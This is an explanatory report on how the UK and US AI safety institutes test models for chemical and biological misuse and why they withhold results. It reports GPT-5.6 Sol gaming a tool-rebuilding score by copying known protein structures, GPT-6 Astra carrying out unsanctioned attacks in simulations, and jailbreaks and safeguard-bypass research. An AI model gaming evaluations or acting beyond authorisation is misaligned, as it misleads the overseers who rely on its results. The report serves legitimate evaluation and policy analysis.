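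As of 23 November 2026, Edison Scientific, the company behind LABBench2, listed results for nine models on its *Benchmarks* page. It had last updated them on 23 March, so they leave out models released since then.

SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with the filters for biological content switched off. The model exceeded every expert score on SecureBio's question sets, though its strong results on agentic tasks were less conclusive. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this later OpenAI model was highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks. SecureBio's questions differ from those in LAB-Bench, but its results and the newer LAB-Bench scores suggest that the joint reports are a poor guide to the frontier models of 2026.

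### Later joint work

The two institutes do not appear to have published another joint report on chemical or biological capabilities. As of 25 November 2026, AISI's list of posts included one later joint evaluation with the US institute, published in July 2026, of the cyber capabilities of the open-weight model Kimi K3.

The institutes have continued to work on biological misuse but have not published joint results. In September 2025, OpenAI said its work with them included joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse. CyberScoop reported that the British institute tested safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August 2025, and that OpenAI gave it versions of the models with the guardrails removed. This information comes from OpenAI and concerns how well the safeguards worked, not how the models compared with experts.

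Joint testing before release also became harder in 2026, because both institutes need access to the same model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites September reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. UK AISI wrote in a letter that month that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The UK's AI minister did not announce a new joint report when British testing resumed in October.

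## What has the US institute published since 2025?

Since it became CAISI in June 2025, the US institute has published evaluations of several named models. NIST's accounts of these evaluations include no score for how well a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. CAISI came closest to publishing such a score in July 2026, when it reported how readily models answer sensitive biology questions, but it did not check whether the answers were right. Three months later, Scale AI published a chemistry test it had developed with the institute.

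Testing for these risks is still part of the institute's job, according to NIST's page for the institute under its latest name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

### Evaluations of named models

Most of CAISI's public evaluations are of Chinese models that anyone can download. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of such models.

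| Model | Date | Subjects of the published results | Chemistry or biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Published September 2025 | Performance, cost, security, political bias, adoption | No separate result in NIST's release |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Model released November 2025 | Cyber security, software, science, mathematics | General science only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tested April 2026 | Cyber security, software, science, mathematics | General science only |
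| GLM-5.2 | Published July 2026 | The same four, plus agent security and safeguards | General science, and willingness to answer sensitive biology questions |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Published July 2026 | Cyber security | None reported |

The first of these evaluations compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on almost all of them, with the largest gaps in software and cyber security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST does not break these figures down by subject, so they don't show how the models handled requests about chemistry or biology.

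Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI tested its scientific knowledge, but the science tests in these evaluations are general. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two of them, GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and the part of FrontierScience that CAISI used has science olympiad problems. Both include chemistry and biology, but they test academic ability rather than the knowledge or practical skill needed to make a weapon.

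GPQA Diamond also no longer separates the leading models well. The five models in CAISI's comparison all scored between 90.4% and 95.5%. GLM-5.2 was 4.1 percentage points behind GPT-5.5, and the standard error of that gap is about

√(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points,

if the two scores' errors are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On a benchmark of writing software exploits, by contrast, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 57.2%. CAISI's published tests can therefore show large differences between models in cyber security, but they have no equivalent for biology or chemistry.

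### What "eight months behind" measures

CAISI also combines its tests into a single scale of overall ability. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

and then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1, and a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10, which is a success rate of about 91%.

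CAISI used an aggregate measure of this kind to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. This estimate does not show how far behind the model was in biology. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI fitted the scale to 15 benchmarks in cyber security, software, science and mathematics, none of which tests chemical or biological misuse. The method also gives each model a single ability score across all subjects, so a model that was unusually good at chemistry would get only a slightly higher score.

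The lag between release dates can differ by subject. GLM-5.2 (June 2026) was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2 (December 2025), a lag of about six months. In cyber security, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a lag of about four months. CAISI has not published an estimate of the lag in chemistry or biology.

### Sensitive biology questions

CAISI used a private set of its own questions for the biology part of its GLM-5.2 assessment. Language models graded whether each answer fully complied with the request. CAISI also measured how detailed each answer was by counting how many of the keywords in the question's rubric appeared in it.

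GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models and gave more detail, but it complied less often than the other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks did not change its ranking against the American models, and they often made its answers less detailed. CAISI shows the results in charts and states only the ranking in the text. It reports using 30 malicious requests and 30 public jailbreaks in its cyber safeguards test, but does not give the corresponding numbers for biology.

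CAISI states that the biology test assesses "compliance and detail, not accuracy". Suppose someone asks a model why a loaf didn't rise, and the rubric lists yeast, temperature, kneading and proving time. An answer that mentions all four gets full marks for detail even if it recommends a temperature that would kill the yeast. The test is therefore evidence of what a model is willing to discuss, but provides little evidence of how much its answers would help.

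Part of the gap may also come from filters rather than from the models' own training to refuse. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with any filters the developer had added. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters, because people who download them would probably use them that way.

### The chemistry questions

DualChem, a question set that Scale AI published in October 2026, is the clearest sign of the institute's recent chemistry work. Scale and the institute made their research agreement in February 2025, when the institute was still US AISI. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government chose the subject. Government specialists then helped decide what the questions should cover.

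The 600 questions, which Scale AI keeps private, deal with laboratory chemistry, including molecule design, synthesis and purification. Each could come from a legitimate researcher or someone with harmful intentions.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) also reports uplift. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use chemistry tasks without a model and about 48% with one. They were not novices by the standard of the laboratory trials, and the tasks did not test whether they could do the chemistry in a laboratory. The announcement does not give the number of participants or a margin of error. It also does not say whether those without a model could use the internet, so the 16-point difference may overstate the uplift.

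With help, the participants scored close to the models' own average of about 50% and well below the best models' 67%. If the tasks were similar to the 600 questions, the participants may have added little to what an average model could do alone.

The models often recognised that a question had possible harmful uses and answered it anyway. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when they judged the risk to be high and the benefit low, but the team found no such pattern. The models' severity ratings also agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. To make a model refuse the most dangerous questions, developers would therefore have to improve both its judgement of risk and its tendency to act on that judgement.

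Scale, which sells testing services to governments, published DualChem. The institute contributed to the test but has not published a conclusion under its own name about any model's chemical capabilities.

### Guidance and work across government

The institute's main guidance on misuse dates from before it became CAISI. US AISI issued a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The voluntary guidelines recommend that developers work out how someone could misuse a planned model, measure that risk, protect the model from theft, and release it only once the risk is under control. They also recommend that developers watch for misuse after release and be open about what they find.

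The second draft added an appendix on applying the guidance to chemical and biological misuse. It also put more weight on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. This is the same idea as uplift, applied to release decisions. The guidance describes how a developer should test and contains no results for particular models.

In October 2024, US AISI also published a request for information on chemical and biological AI models, mainly specialised tools such as those that design proteins, rather than chatbots. It asked how developers should assess these tools' dangerous capabilities, how they could reduce the risk of misuse, and what happens when the tools are used together with other AI models. Batalis and Venkatram (2024) replied for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in *RFI Response*. Like NIST AI 800-1, the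 request came from the institute under its old name and leadership, and it gathered opinions rather than measurements.

US AISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce in November 2024, and CAISI still convenes it. Its first members came from agencies including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and its subjects included chemical and biological security. NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes the taskforce's role as giving regular feedback on AI and national security, but mentions no TRAINS report. Any contribution TRAINS has made to chemical and biological testing has probably gone straight to the testers.

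The institute has had staff with a background in biology. Steph Guerra, a biologist who now works on biosecurity at RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she built up the government's capacity at NIST to test AI models for national security vulnerabilities. She does not say which biological tests the team ran.

The White House was also becoming more involved in running the institute in 2026. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the institute, and that three senior institute staff would move to work for those officials. The report did not name the three, so it is unclear whether any of them works on biology or chemistry.

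### Tests without published results

CAISI runs many more evaluations than it publishes. When NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The two joint reports of 2024 and the evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi models that CAISI had published by then cover seven named models. Even if the 40 include the evaluations of all seven, most have no public report. NIST does not say how many dealt with chemistry or biology.

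If CAISI has published no chemical or biological result for a model, it may not have tested the model, or it may have kept the result classified or shared it only with the developer. The most likely explanation depends partly on where the model comes from.

For American models, the best-supported explanation is that CAISI tested at least some of them and gave the results to the developers. NIST lists information-sharing and voluntary product improvements among the purposes of the agreements, and developers would need the test results to make those improvements. US AISI did the same in 2024, when it tested the biology skills of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 and showed the developers its findings before release.

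CAISI also has the access it would need to test for chemical and biological capabilities, because developers often give it models with weaker safeguards or none. For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer filters switched off. Given this access and its instructions to focus on biosecurity and chemical weapons, it would be odd if CAISI had never run such tests.

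Still, this is an inference, because NIST has not said that any of the unpublished evaluations tested chemical or biological capabilities. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had worked with the institutes on safeguards against biological misuse, but this is only weak evidence about CAISI because the details CyberScoop reported concern the British institute.

There is less evidence for classified results. The 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies may take part, but the agreements do not show that CAISI has run such a test. CAISI's mandate is to lead *unclassified* evaluations, so another agency might lead the classified work. A single test could also produce a general warning for the developer and classified details for the government.

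CAISI is unlikely to have shared biology results for Chinese open-weight models only with their developers. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own servers, and it has announced no testing agreement with either company. More likely, it either did not test what these models could contribute to a weapon or did so and kept the results within the government. According to CAISI, it did not assess whether GLM-5.2's answers to its biology questions were accurate, so at least that test did not measure the model's potential contribution to a weapon.

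## What have the institutes found about open-weight models and specialised biological AI tools?

UK AISI published two studies of specialised biological AI tools on 26 October 2026. In one, general-purpose coding agents rebuilt some functions of two published tools but did not clearly succeed with a third, more complex one. In the other, leaving viral proteins out of the training data made a model worse at tasks involving viruses, but further training on the missing data undid this for less than $80. The institutes have also estimated how far general-purpose open-weight models trail closed ones, but have not published an estimate for biology or chemistry.

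### How a protein model differs from a chatbot

A chatbot learns mainly from text, whereas a *protein language model* learns from protein sequences, which biologists write as strings of letters, one for each amino acid. ESM-2, a widely used family of these models, learns by predicting hidden letters from the rest of the sequence. Researchers can use it to estimate the effect of a mutation. If the model gives the new letter a much lower probability than the original, the mutation is more likely to damage the protein. Unlike a chatbot, the model can't explain an experiment or answer a question in English.

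Other specialised tools design new proteins or small molecules. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers usually release such models with open weights, and that their small size makes them easier to train, share and modify than large language models.

Using these tools in a complex project normally takes deep expertise, but RAND warns that AI agents may reduce the expertise needed. R&D World's *Cradle’s CEO on the AI agent boom* explains that a coding agent can run other programs, including protein models. A user could then describe a goal in ordinary language and leave the agent to operate the tool. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) points out that an agent and a biological tool together may have capabilities that tests of either alone would miss.

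Agents can also write and train software, so they might build a biological tool as well as use one.

### Can coding agents rebuild a biological tool?

Some developers publish a paper about a tool but withhold its code. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) gives two reasons for this: protecting the tool's commercial value and limiting its misuse. Withholding the code achieves neither if an agent can recreate the tool from the published description.

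*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by UK AISI and SecureBio, gave coding agents three tools to rebuild. ProteinMPNN proposes an amino acid sequence for a protein of a given shape, and RFdiffusion3 generates protein shapes. The code for both is public. The third is a closed-source tool for designing molecules, which the study does not name because of commercial sensitivity.

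The study tested two closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two open-weight ones, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. A fifth model, Claude Fable 5, refused the task. Each agent had the training data, 12 hours on a single graphics processor and no internet access. In half the attempts it could read the full paper about the tool, and in the other half only the abstract. There were three attempts for each combination, 72 in all.

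A separate computer then scored each rebuilt tool on one measure:

fidelity = rebuilt tool's score ÷ original tool's score × 100%.

The table gives the average fidelity when the agents had the full paper. The costs are averages per attempt and include both the model and the processor.

| Tool | What the score measures | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-2.4T | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
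| Closed molecular design tool | Share of outputs that are valid molecules | 100.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.9% | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN | Share of a protein's original amino acids recovered | 109.5% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Share of generated shapes that pass a folding check | 22.8% | 99.6% (by copying) | 0% | 18.2% | $31 |

An agent can exceed 100% fidelity without having built a better tool, because the agents could measure their progress on the chosen score and focus on raising it, while the original developers also had other aims.

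The closed tool is the most relevant to keeping code secret, but its test was the easiest. A molecule counted as "valid" if it obeyed basic chemical rules, whether or not it would do anything useful. Every agent's rebuild scored about as well as the original, so the test could not distinguish good rebuilds from mediocre ones. The agents did produce varied molecules, most of which were not in the training data.

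The agents did well on ProteinMPNN, which was a harder test. They averaged 92% of the published performance with the full paper and 85% with only the abstract. The developers' own training code reached 89% when the researchers ran it under the same 12-hour limit. However, the four agents may have remembered parts of the public code from their own training. A language-model review of the transcripts found clear or possible signs of this in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, compared with three of 24 for the closed tool. The abstract-only score may therefore overstate how well an agent could rebuild an unfamiliar tool.

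No attempt clearly succeeded on RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol got its high scores by returning known protein structures from a lookup table instead of training a model to generate new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% in its two best attempts, but almost none of its shapes contained beta sheets, a common structural element found in 98 of the original tool's 100 shapes. The 12-hour limit may have made the task impossible, since the developers' own code scored 0% under it, and an agent might do better with more computing time.

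The study also tested only part of what each tool does, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues caution that three tools are too few for general conclusions. All the agents had the training data, which a developer worried about misuse might withhold. The study therefore doesn't show whether an agent could rebuild a complex tool whose code and data are both private.

### Does filtering the training data make a model safer?

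*Training-data filtering* means removing material on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns it. The method appeals to developers of open-weight models because anyone who downloads a model can remove its external filters and often train away its refusals. According to UK AISI, some developers have cited training-data filtering as a reason they can release their weights.

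Earlier results from filtering chatbots' training data were encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the University of Oxford, UK AISI and the research group EleutherAI, language models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the subject that had been removed. UK AISI wrote in August 2025 that filtering could resist such training more than ten times as well as defences added later. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) that filtering cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, relative to chance, while preserving its useful abilities.

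In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) asked whether this would hold for protein models. The team, which included UK AISI staff, trained ESM-2-style models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on the full data and others on filtered versions. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11%.

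Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting hidden letters in viral proteins, but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size. The researchers also tested how well each model's ranking of mutations by their effects agreed with laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Gain from the smallest model to the largest | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
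|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the data | +0.196 | +0.232 |
| Trained without viral proteins | +0.071 | +0.231 |

The filtered models got only 36% of the usual benefit of greater size on viral proteins (0.071 ÷ 0.196), but nearly all of it on other proteins, which is the evidence that filtering is selective. Its effect also varied among virus families. About three quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting hidden letters came from one family, and filtering barely affected the mutation predictions for some others.

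The protection did not last when the researchers trained the filtered models on the sequences they had removed. They estimated that fully restoring the lost capabilities, even in the largest model, would take 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, and cost $47 to $79. The estimate excludes the work of finding the data, but most of the relevant protein data is already public.

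By the same calculation, recovery would cost only about $15 for a smaller model with 650 million parameters. The largest model has 4.6 times as many parameters and needed roughly three to six times as much computing. If that trend continued, undoing the filter on a model ten times larger than the largest would cost between $250 and $1,100. This crude projection from two model sizes suggests that a protein model would have to be very large before cost alone deterred an organised group.

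The result for chatbots looks less secure in this light. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had a suitable dataset. A *Deep Ignorance* co-author had said in a University of Oxford (2025) press release that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim is too strong, because filtering was much harder to undo than the alternatives but still inexpensive to reverse. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, also questions the value of filtering for models that learn from DNA.

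UK AISI's post calls filtering "not necessarily durable", while the paper calls it not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data. The paper's wording describes the tested models better, while the post's wording allows for other kinds of model. The researchers used only one model design, trained each model once and gave it much less training than the original ESM-2 received. They think longer training would have made filtering more effective. They also measured how well the models predict facts about viral proteins, and nobody has established how such scores relate to the risk of harm.

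### Should developers vet the users of these tools?

*Managed access* means giving a tool only to users whom its provider has vetted, often through a service the provider controls. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes basing the level of access on the tool's risk and what the user needs it for, and says providers should balance security against fair access for legitimate researchers. Google DeepMind plans to explore offering trusted access to its specialised science models through the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

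The filtering study strengthens the case for this practice. If users can easily undo the safeguards inside a downloaded model, the provider's best remaining protection is to keep the model on its own computers, where it can check who the users are, watch for misuse and withdraw access. NTI adds that controlling access makes it harder for users to remove a tool's other safeguards. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that identity checks will become more important as agents get better at retraining biological models.

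ReproBAIT provides the best argument against relying on vetting. A person who rebuilds a tool never has to apply for access, and the provider can't monitor the copy. The agents' attempts to rebuild tools cost tens of dollars each, and one of the open-weight agents, Kimi K3, reached 98% fidelity on ProteinMPNN in its best attempt. A company that hosts a closed agent can make it refuse such work, but nobody can enforce a refusal on a model that people run themselves. Vetting also can't restrict tools that are already public, and it delays honest scientists, who may need a tool to check another team's results.

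The value of managed access therefore depends on what else the developer publishes. It can do little to protect a small tool whose method and training data are public, but it offers more protection for a complex tool whose data is private. Cutting details from the paper may not help much. Giving agents the full paper raised average fidelity on ProteinMPNN by only about 8 percentage points, although the agents' memory of the tool may have made the paper less useful. Withholding data that is not yet public is more promising, because Maiwald and colleagues found that their models predicted a viral family well only after training on proteins from that family, and that training on other families helped little.

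RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) treats managed access as one layer of defence, alongside screening synthetic DNA orders, detecting misuse early, responding quickly to an attack, and identifying who was behind it. Given the evidence from these two studies, that role is sensible.

### How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

Like open biological tools, general-purpose open-weight models matter because their developers cannot withdraw them. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Neither these figures nor CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro measures chemical or biological misuse.

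A lag in months depends on how fast the leading models are improving as well as on the difference in scores:

lag ≈ gap in score ÷ frontier's gain per month.

An open model that is 12 points behind the frontier in both cyber security and biology is four months behind in cyber security if the frontier gains 3 points a month there, and a year behind in biology if the frontier gains 1 point a month. The gap in points will usually differ between the two fields as well.

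Developers get much faster feedback when they train a model on coding than on laboratory work. They may also filter biological material out of an open model and leave its coding ability intact, so the model would trail further in biology than in cyber security. But a developer that trains heavily on scientific papers might narrow the gap in biology first.

Even within ReproBAIT, the gap between open and closed models varied too much by task to be described as a single number of months. Kimi K3 almost matched Claude Opus 5 on the closed molecular tool. On ProteinMPNN, Kimi K3 was more than 17 percentage points behind Claude Opus 5 but slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

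People may be able to get dangerous help from open-weight models before those models match closed ones in ability. RAND researchers tested several open-weight models and found that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. A less capable open model could therefore be more useful to a malicious user than a closed model that refuses to answer.

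## How much do the institutes disclose, and why do they hold back?

Neither institute has published a conclusion about how dangerous a named frontier model is in chemistry or biology. UK AISI publishes its most relevant results without naming the models, and the US institute has named models mainly in tests of ordinary biology. UK AISI has said that until December 2025 it shared its results mainly within government and with companies. It now publishes results for named models in cyber security, so it does not treat all dangerous capabilities alike.

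### What each publication contains

In the table, a "conclusion about risk" means a judgement of how dangerous a model is, not how well it did on a test.

| Publication | Models named? | Questions public? | Scores given? | Human baseline? | Conclusion about risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's update, May 2024 | No, colour names | No | Yes, by colour name | Yes | No |
| Joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 (US biology tests) | Yes | Yes | In charts | Yes | No |
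| Joint report on o1, December 2024 (US biology tests) | Yes | Yes | In charts | Yes | No |
| Both joint reports (UK biology tests) | Yes | No | No | Not stated | No |
| Frontier AI Trends report, December 2025 | No | No | Some in the text, others in charts | Yes | Only about AI in general |
| Study of coding agents, October 2026 | Yes, but not one of the tools they rebuilt | Partly, with example prompts | Yes, for every attempt | No | Only about controls on access |
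| Study of data filtering, October 2026 | Yes, models trained for the study | Partly | Yes | No | No |

UK AISI tends to name models when a task is harmless and omit their names when the task is sensitive. It named o1-preview when publishing the petunia task. In the study of coding agents, Muthupandiyan and colleagues name every agent and give the score for each of the 72 attempts. But UK AISI does not appear to have published a named model's score on its private question sets or its dual-use protocol tasks.

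The closest thing to a conclusion about risk is UK AISI's statement in the Trends report that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding", which is about AI as a whole. The institute also says it assesses models against the capability thresholds at which developers' own policies call for stronger safeguards, but the report includes none of those assessments.

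### What the institutes leave out

The colour names used in May 2024 let readers compare models only within that publication. Readers learned how often Green answered harmful questions, but people who used Green could not tell that it was their model. Readers also could not compare the result with the developer's own tests or look for the same model in a later report.

In the Trends report, UK AISI dropped even the colour names from its chemistry and biology charts. It says it wanted to show broad trends and did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". The charts still show release dates, so the models are only partly anonymous. The first model to beat the chemistry experts came out in the third quarter of 2024. That could be o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September, but other developers also released models that quarter, so readers cannot confirm the guess.

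UK AISI also anonymises some tasks. For the image tests, it gives the field, the experts' score and a few general examples of the problems, but it doesn't identify the experiments. A biologist outside the institute therefore can't judge whether a model helped with a difficult step or a routine one. In its protocol-writing study, however, the institute said that the task was viral recovery.

Leaving out a whole domain hides much more. In both joint reports, US AISI and UK AISI say in identical wording that UK AISI is not publishing its biology findings "at this time". Readers don't know what kinds of test UK AISI ran or whether it had an expert baseline. The wording leaves room for later publication, but two years later UK AISI's list of posts had no entry for those findings.

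Some omissions are hard to explain by security concerns. For example, the protocol-writing study does not report its group sizes or success rates. These figures would not help anyone make a weapon, and they would have made the study's odds ratio harder to misread.

The October 2026 studies are much more open about results, but they hold back materials. Maiwald and colleagues did not release their protein models, the filtered or removed data, or their retraining code, but they describe the method in enough detail for a well-equipped team to repeat the work. *Deep Ignorance*, the earlier filtering study involving UK AISI, was more open with its materials. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* directs readers to a website with the paper and the models. UK AISI and its partners may have become more cautious since 2025, or they may consider protein models more sensitive than chatbots.

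### Cyber results for named models

The joint US AISI and UK AISI report on o1 has no British biology results, but it gives the British cyber results in detail. The British team used 47 cyber challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. o1 solved 79% of the tasks for a technical non-expert at least once in ten attempts, compared with 90% for the best comparison model. On tasks for a cyber security apprentice, both figures were 46%.

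UK AISI also described the limits of its cyber tests of o1. Only two tasks required expert skill, and none required the skill of a state-backed attacker, so readers can tell that even a perfect score would have been weak evidence of how much o1 could help a hostile government. UK AISI has not published a comparable account of which kinds of attacker its biology tests cover.

In 2026 UK AISI published cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and compared the open-weight models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 with closed ones. It also ranked models, describing GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest it had tested on cyber tasks. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

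The institute's list had no equivalent for chemistry or biology as of 25 November 2026. The study of coding agents comes closest, but it tests whether named models can rebuild biological software, which is only indirectly related to making a weapon. In the US, CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 and other named models measured only how compliant and detailed their answers were.

UK AISI has not explained why it treats the two fields differently. One plausible reason is that defenders can do more with cyber results. A company that learns a new model is good at finding software flaws can use the model to find and fix its own, but a hospital has no similarly quick response to learning that a model is good at virology. Another is that cyber testers have many harmless tasks to use, such as puzzles from public competitions and attacks on simulated networks.

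These are good reasons to take more care with biological tasks, but they do not justify withholding every score. UK AISI published o1's results on its private cyber challenges without publishing the challenges, and it could do the same in biology.

### Reasons the institutes give

An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from publishing true information. UK AISI says it does not disclose the details of high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse". This reason is convincing for the tasks themselves, because a list of the points at which dangerous experiments go wrong, with experts' notes on the right answers, would help a malicious group even if the group had no AI model.

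The argument is weaker for scores, because nobody can learn biology from an average over 280 questions. A malicious user could use named models' scores to choose a model, but developers and SecureBio have already published such scores for biology, so UK AISI's figure would often add little. It would add most for a capable open-weight model that few others had tested, because the developer could not withdraw the model or force users to keep its safeguards.

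Publishing a low result can also be hazardous. If UK AISI listed the tasks at which models still fail, a malicious group would know where it needed a human specialist. The institute evidently accepts some of this risk, since it reported that models put pieces of DNA together in the wrong order.

Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that the central finding of their filtering study could be an information hazard, because it shows how few resources someone needs to undo the filtering. They published it because developers need to know that they must also control access to their models or data. To reduce the risk, they withheld the models, data and code. Withholding the code may achieve less than withholding the models, since Muthupandiyan and colleagues found that coding agents given the training data could recreate selected functions of some biological tools from a published description.

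UK AISI has also published research on attacks, including an automated technique, introduced in February 2026, for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended models. The institute is therefore willing to publish some hazardous findings, and outsiders can reasonably ask how it decides which ones to publish.

UK AISI's other stated reason for keeping questions private is to prevent developers from training models on the answers. Suppose a model would score 50% on questions it had never seen, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the set. Its score would be

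(0.2 × 100%) + (0.8 × 50%) = 60%.

The extra 10 points would look like progress in biology even though the model had only memorised the test. The institute would then have to pay experts to write and check new questions.

This is a strong reason to keep the questions private, but not a reason to withhold scores or names. Keeping the questions private also depends partly on the developers. When UK AISI tests a model that runs on a developer's computers, the questions have to pass through those computers, and the institute relies on the developer not to train on the questions.

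Among the publications in the table, only the study of coding agents gives commercial reasons for withholding information. Muthupandiyan and colleagues use a generic label for a closed-source biological tool "because of commercial sensitivity", and they leave out the date of its paper so that readers can't identify it. This makes the result harder to check, because the researchers couldn't run the original tool and instead compared the agents' versions with figures its developers had published. Readers who don't know the tool's name can't look those figures up.

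### Reasons that outsiders can only infer

Some findings may depend on classified knowledge. In 2023 the UK government gave the need for sensitive knowledge as a reason to test models itself. This may also be a reason for the institute to withhold particular results, though the government did not say so. If a specialist judged that a model's answer solved a problem that had held back a real weapons programme, publishing that judgement could reveal the problem.

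Classification doesn't explain well why the institutes withhold the rest, such as the names of models that answered ordinary questions about laboratory technique. The involvement of security agencies doesn't rule out publication either. US AISI and UK AISI published the scores from their o1 tests, even though specialists from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's attempts at the American cyber tasks.

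AI developers have commercial reasons to want some findings kept private. A company may not want a government to announce that a rival's model is better, or to describe faults in a model the company has not yet released. UK AISI's decision not to compare developers in the Trends report would suit such companies, but the institute attributed it to the report's purpose. The institute has since compared named models in cyber security.

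Fear of losing access is another possible motive, because UK AISI can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees. There is little sign so far that the institute has lost access because of unwelcome publicity. UK AISI published its findings about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on 28 September 2026. Two weeks later, the UK's AI minister announced that the institute had resumed testing models, after an interruption that press reports blamed on the US government. Still, a company might be less willing to accept a biological finding than a cyber one, since its own safety policy might then require it to restrict or delay a product.

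Open-weight models help distinguish between these two explanations. UK AISI can run GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 without anyone's permission, and it has published cyber results for all three but no biological results. If it were holding back mainly for fear of offending developers, it would probably have published both. The lack of biological results fits better with concern about misuse, although AISI may not have run the tests. For closed models, it could have several motives at once.

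An institute may also withhold all its results in a domain so that its silence doesn't reveal which ones are alarming. If it published every reassuring result and withheld every alarming one, readers would soon learn to treat a missing result as alarming. UK AISI has not said that it follows this policy, but the policy would explain why it used an identical sentence for two different models.

### The case for publishing more

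Nobody outside government can repeat UK AISI's main chemical and biological tests, but the American tests of 2024 used LAB-Bench, and anyone can download it and put the same questions to a model. Replication matters because testers make mistakes. UK AISI itself found and published that it had relied on an autograder that was too lenient in the petunia task, but outsiders might find other problems if they could see more of the tests.

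A defender of secrecy could reply that an allied government can repeat the tests in private, and that independent researchers can put their own questions to the same models. Independent testing has already been useful. For example, SecureBio's virology questions gave results similar to UK AISI's image tests. But it would not reveal an error in a particular UK AISI score, and researchers can't try to reproduce a score without knowing which model was tested.

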